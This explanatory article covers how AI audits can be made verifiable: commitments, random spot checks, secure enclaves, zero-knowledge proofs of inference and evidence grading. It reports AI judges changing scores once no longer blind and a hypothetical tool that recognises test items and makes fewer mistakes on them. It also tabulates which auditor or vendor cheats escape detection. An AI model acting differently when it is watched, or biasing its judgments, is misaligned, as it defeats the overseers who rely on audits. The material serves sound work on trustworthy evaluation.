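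*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) states that a commitment must be binding, meaning that nobody can find a second file that fits the published string, and hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the file. A plain hash doesn't hide contents that are easy to guess. If the auditor published the hash of its pass mark, a vendor could hash every whole number from 0 to 500 and see which one matched. The auditor therefore adds a long random number to each item before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until it opens the commitment.

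The vendor can commit to its model in the same way, so that it can't switch models unnoticed. It should do so before it sees any tests. In the workflow that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes, the vendor sees the audit data first, which would give it a chance to prepare a model for that data.

### A worked example with 500 prompts

Suppose each test prompt is a question about which of two résumés is stronger, and the résumés differ only in the applicant's name. The right answer is "equal", and the pass mark is 475 right answers out of 500.

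1. The auditor hashes each prompt separately, with its own random number, and does the same for the scoring rule and the pass mark. It sends the 502 strings to a regulator, who records the date.
2. The vendor commits to the version under test and agrees to keep it available.
3. The auditor runs the prompts. It sends the regulator a numbered list of 500 passes and fails, and a commitment to each answer.
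4. Only now does the regulator pick 50 of the 500 at random.
5. The auditor opens those 50 prompts and answers, the scoring rule and the pass mark. The regulator checks them against the strings, runs the 50 prompts on the same version and grades the answers.

The regulator has now seen a tenth of the prompts, and the public has seen none. If the tool really failed 40 prompts, the auditor would have had to turn at least 15 fails into passes to clear it. A random sample of 50 prompts will include at least one of those 15 about 80% of the time. Checking 90 prompts would raise that to 95%. Falsified results are harder to detect when the tool is close to passing. If it failed only 30 prompts, the auditor would need to change just 5, and the regulator would catch it 41% of the time.

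The check is better at catching wrong results than skipped work. Suppose the auditor runs 250 prompts and writes "equal" for the rest. The regulator has an 88% chance of finding a false answer if the tool would have failed 20 of the skipped prompts, but only a 19% chance if it would have failed 2.

| What the auditor or vendor does | Whether the regulator's check catches it |
| --- | --- |
| Lowers the pass mark after seeing the results | Yes |
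| Replaces 15 failed prompts, or turns 15 fails into passes | About 80% of the time |
| Skips prompts and guesses the answers | Only if some guesses are wrong |
| Writes 500 easy prompts at the start | No, unless the regulator notices from the 50 that they are easy |
| Shows the vendor the prompts in advance | No |
| Commits to several test sets and opens only the one the tool passed | No, unless the regulator counts every commitment |
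| Gives customers a different version from the one tested | No |

All this assumes that the tool gives the same answer each time. If its answers vary, the regulator can't treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating.

The regulator can require auditors to report every test they start, to stop them from repeating a test until the tool passes. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes such a rule for checking the work of AI research agents. Each audit, even an unfinished one, uses up part of an error budget fixed in advance. For example, if the regulator will accept a 5% chance of passing a bad tool and the vendor may try five times, each attempt must have at most a 1% chance of passing it.

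Graders can also commit to their grades before they learn whose answers they are grading. In a pilot for *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), AI models acting as judges changed their scores on some tasks once they were no longer blind.

### Running the test in protected hardware

Attested execution can hide the prompts from a vendor that runs the tool on its own servers, which a commitment doesn't do. The model is tested inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

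*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains why the auditor and the vendor can both trust an enclave. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that nobody else can forge. When the enclave starts, it hashes the software it is running and signs the hash, producing an attestation. The auditor and the vendor each compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to, and send in the tests and the model only if the two match.

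*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves. The vendor uploads an encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. The attestation goes into a public log. Under the full design, customers would use the model in another enclave, which would run only a model whose hash matched the audited model's.

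The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The test was slow and expensive because Amazon's enclaves couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run such models. Costs are per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Set-up | Cost | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
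| Ordinary processors, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processors, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as similar processors without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that ratio compares the processors without an enclave with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 58.9%. They expected that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

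Newer hardware has made enclaves much more practical. Trask and colleagues used an Nvidia GPU with its own enclave and reported a computing overhead of under 5%. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. The team also tested the model on a private set of prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute.

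The Gemini test still required a lot of trust in Google. The evaluators couldn't inspect all the code in the enclave because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much work, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the model and ran both the cloud service and the service that signed and verified the attestation. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the enclave software, though they disclose these weaknesses. They report that the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review rather than computing overhead.

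Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this makes a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model and the tests.

### Proving a result without showing the inputs

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that shows that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing some or all of the inputs. The computer running the computation turns every step into equations and commits to the numbers in them. It encodes those numbers so that a single false step would change much of the code, then answers spot checks that it can't predict, so a cheat would be extremely unlikely to pass. Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip's manufacturer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*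 (2026) explains that checking such a proof takes little computation and that most of the computation goes into producing it.

FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, after the computer spends about 39 minutes committing to the model. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and the recipient can check it in about 17 seconds. Running the model with proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running it normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

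That is too slow for most everyday use, but it may be practical for an audit. If each of the 500 prompts is 1,024 tokens long, FlashProve could commit to the model and prove all 500 replies in about two hours on one GPU. The regulator could check a random 50 in about 14 minutes.

FlashProve hides the model's parameters, but the vendor would see the auditor's prompts because it has to run them to produce the proof. An auditor that wants to keep its prompts from the vendor still needs an enclave.

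*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents an alternative to FlashProve, lists further limits. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, which might be enough for a tool that answers "equal" but not for one that writes a paragraph. The proof also applies to a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers. In two sets of text, this version's top choice for the next token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If customers get the ordinary model, the proof therefore applies to a slightly different model from the one they use.

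Sable covers whole replies, and on one GPU it proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's parameters, so Solberg intends it for models that anyone can already download. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs less computation and resembles the regulator's check of 50 prompts. The vendor commits to a record of the model's calculation and reveals only randomly chosen parts of it.

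### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the evidence in audits of AI agents from 0 to 3, according to whose tampering it would reveal.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering it would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The AI agent's own account of what it did | None |
| 1 | Logs kept by the company that runs the agent | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed records, committed to a log that an outsider witnesses | Also changes by anyone after the commitment |
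| 3 | Records produced inside an enclave or with a proof of the model's work | Also fabrication before the commitment |

An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. In the example of 500 prompts, signed commitments in a witnessed log would reach grade 2. The auditor could still have invented an answer before committing to it, so the regulator has to rerun some prompts. Even grade 3 evidence fails if someone steals the chip's signing keys.

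The grades concern tampering, but a record can be genuine and still incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, its software had stopped exactly at its size limit. Half a page still produces a valid hash, which an enclave would sign. If the auditor in the earlier example had dropped the ten incomplete applications before making its commitment, every later check would still confirm that the other 90 were intact. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the auditor finished collecting it, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why.

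### Who uses these tools

Enclaves are at the pilot stage. In 2024, OpenMined ran a small trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using an old model and five rows of test data. MLCommons has since evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in a Google enclave, and the Gemini tests followed. FlashProve and Sable are research software that anyone can download. No commercial AI auditor seems to routinely offer attested tests or zero-knowledge proofs.

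Free software can produce a commitment in seconds, without special hardware. Before the audit starts, a retailer can ask the auditor to commit to the test set, the scoring rule and the pass mark, and can name a regulator or another outsider who may open the commitment later. Agreeing would reveal nothing, so the auditor would have trouble citing trade secrets as a reason to refuse.

### What these tools can't prove

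These tools can prove that an auditor followed a stated procedure on a given model, but not that the tests measure anything important. An auditor could commit to 500 prompts about men's and women's names, run them in an enclave, prove every answer, and still miss that the model marks down anyone over 50. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result of a badly designed audit with excellent evidence "well-attested irrelevance".

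Proof about the tested model also doesn't show that customers get the same model. Customers could check this if the vendor ran every request in an enclave or attached a proof to every reply, but proving every reply currently takes too much computation. Matching the model may not be enough, because the vendor can change the instructions that steer it without changing a hash that covers only its parameters.

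*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes testing on real work instead. Before any applications arrive, the auditor picks random positions in the queue, such as the 14th and the 92nd, and publishes a commitment to the list. After the tool has processed those applications, the auditor judges its decisions, then reveals the list to show that it didn't choose convenient applications. The tool can't behave better for the audit because it can't detect which applications the auditor will examine.

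Suppose the tool makes mistakes on 10% of real applications, but recognises 80% of ordinary test items as tests and makes half as many mistakes on those. An ordinary audit would measure an error rate of 6% (10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)), whereas the sealed sample would give about 10%. The sample would also come from the version that the retailer uses. However, the auditor would need access to real applicants' records and a way to tell which of the sampled decisions were wrong.
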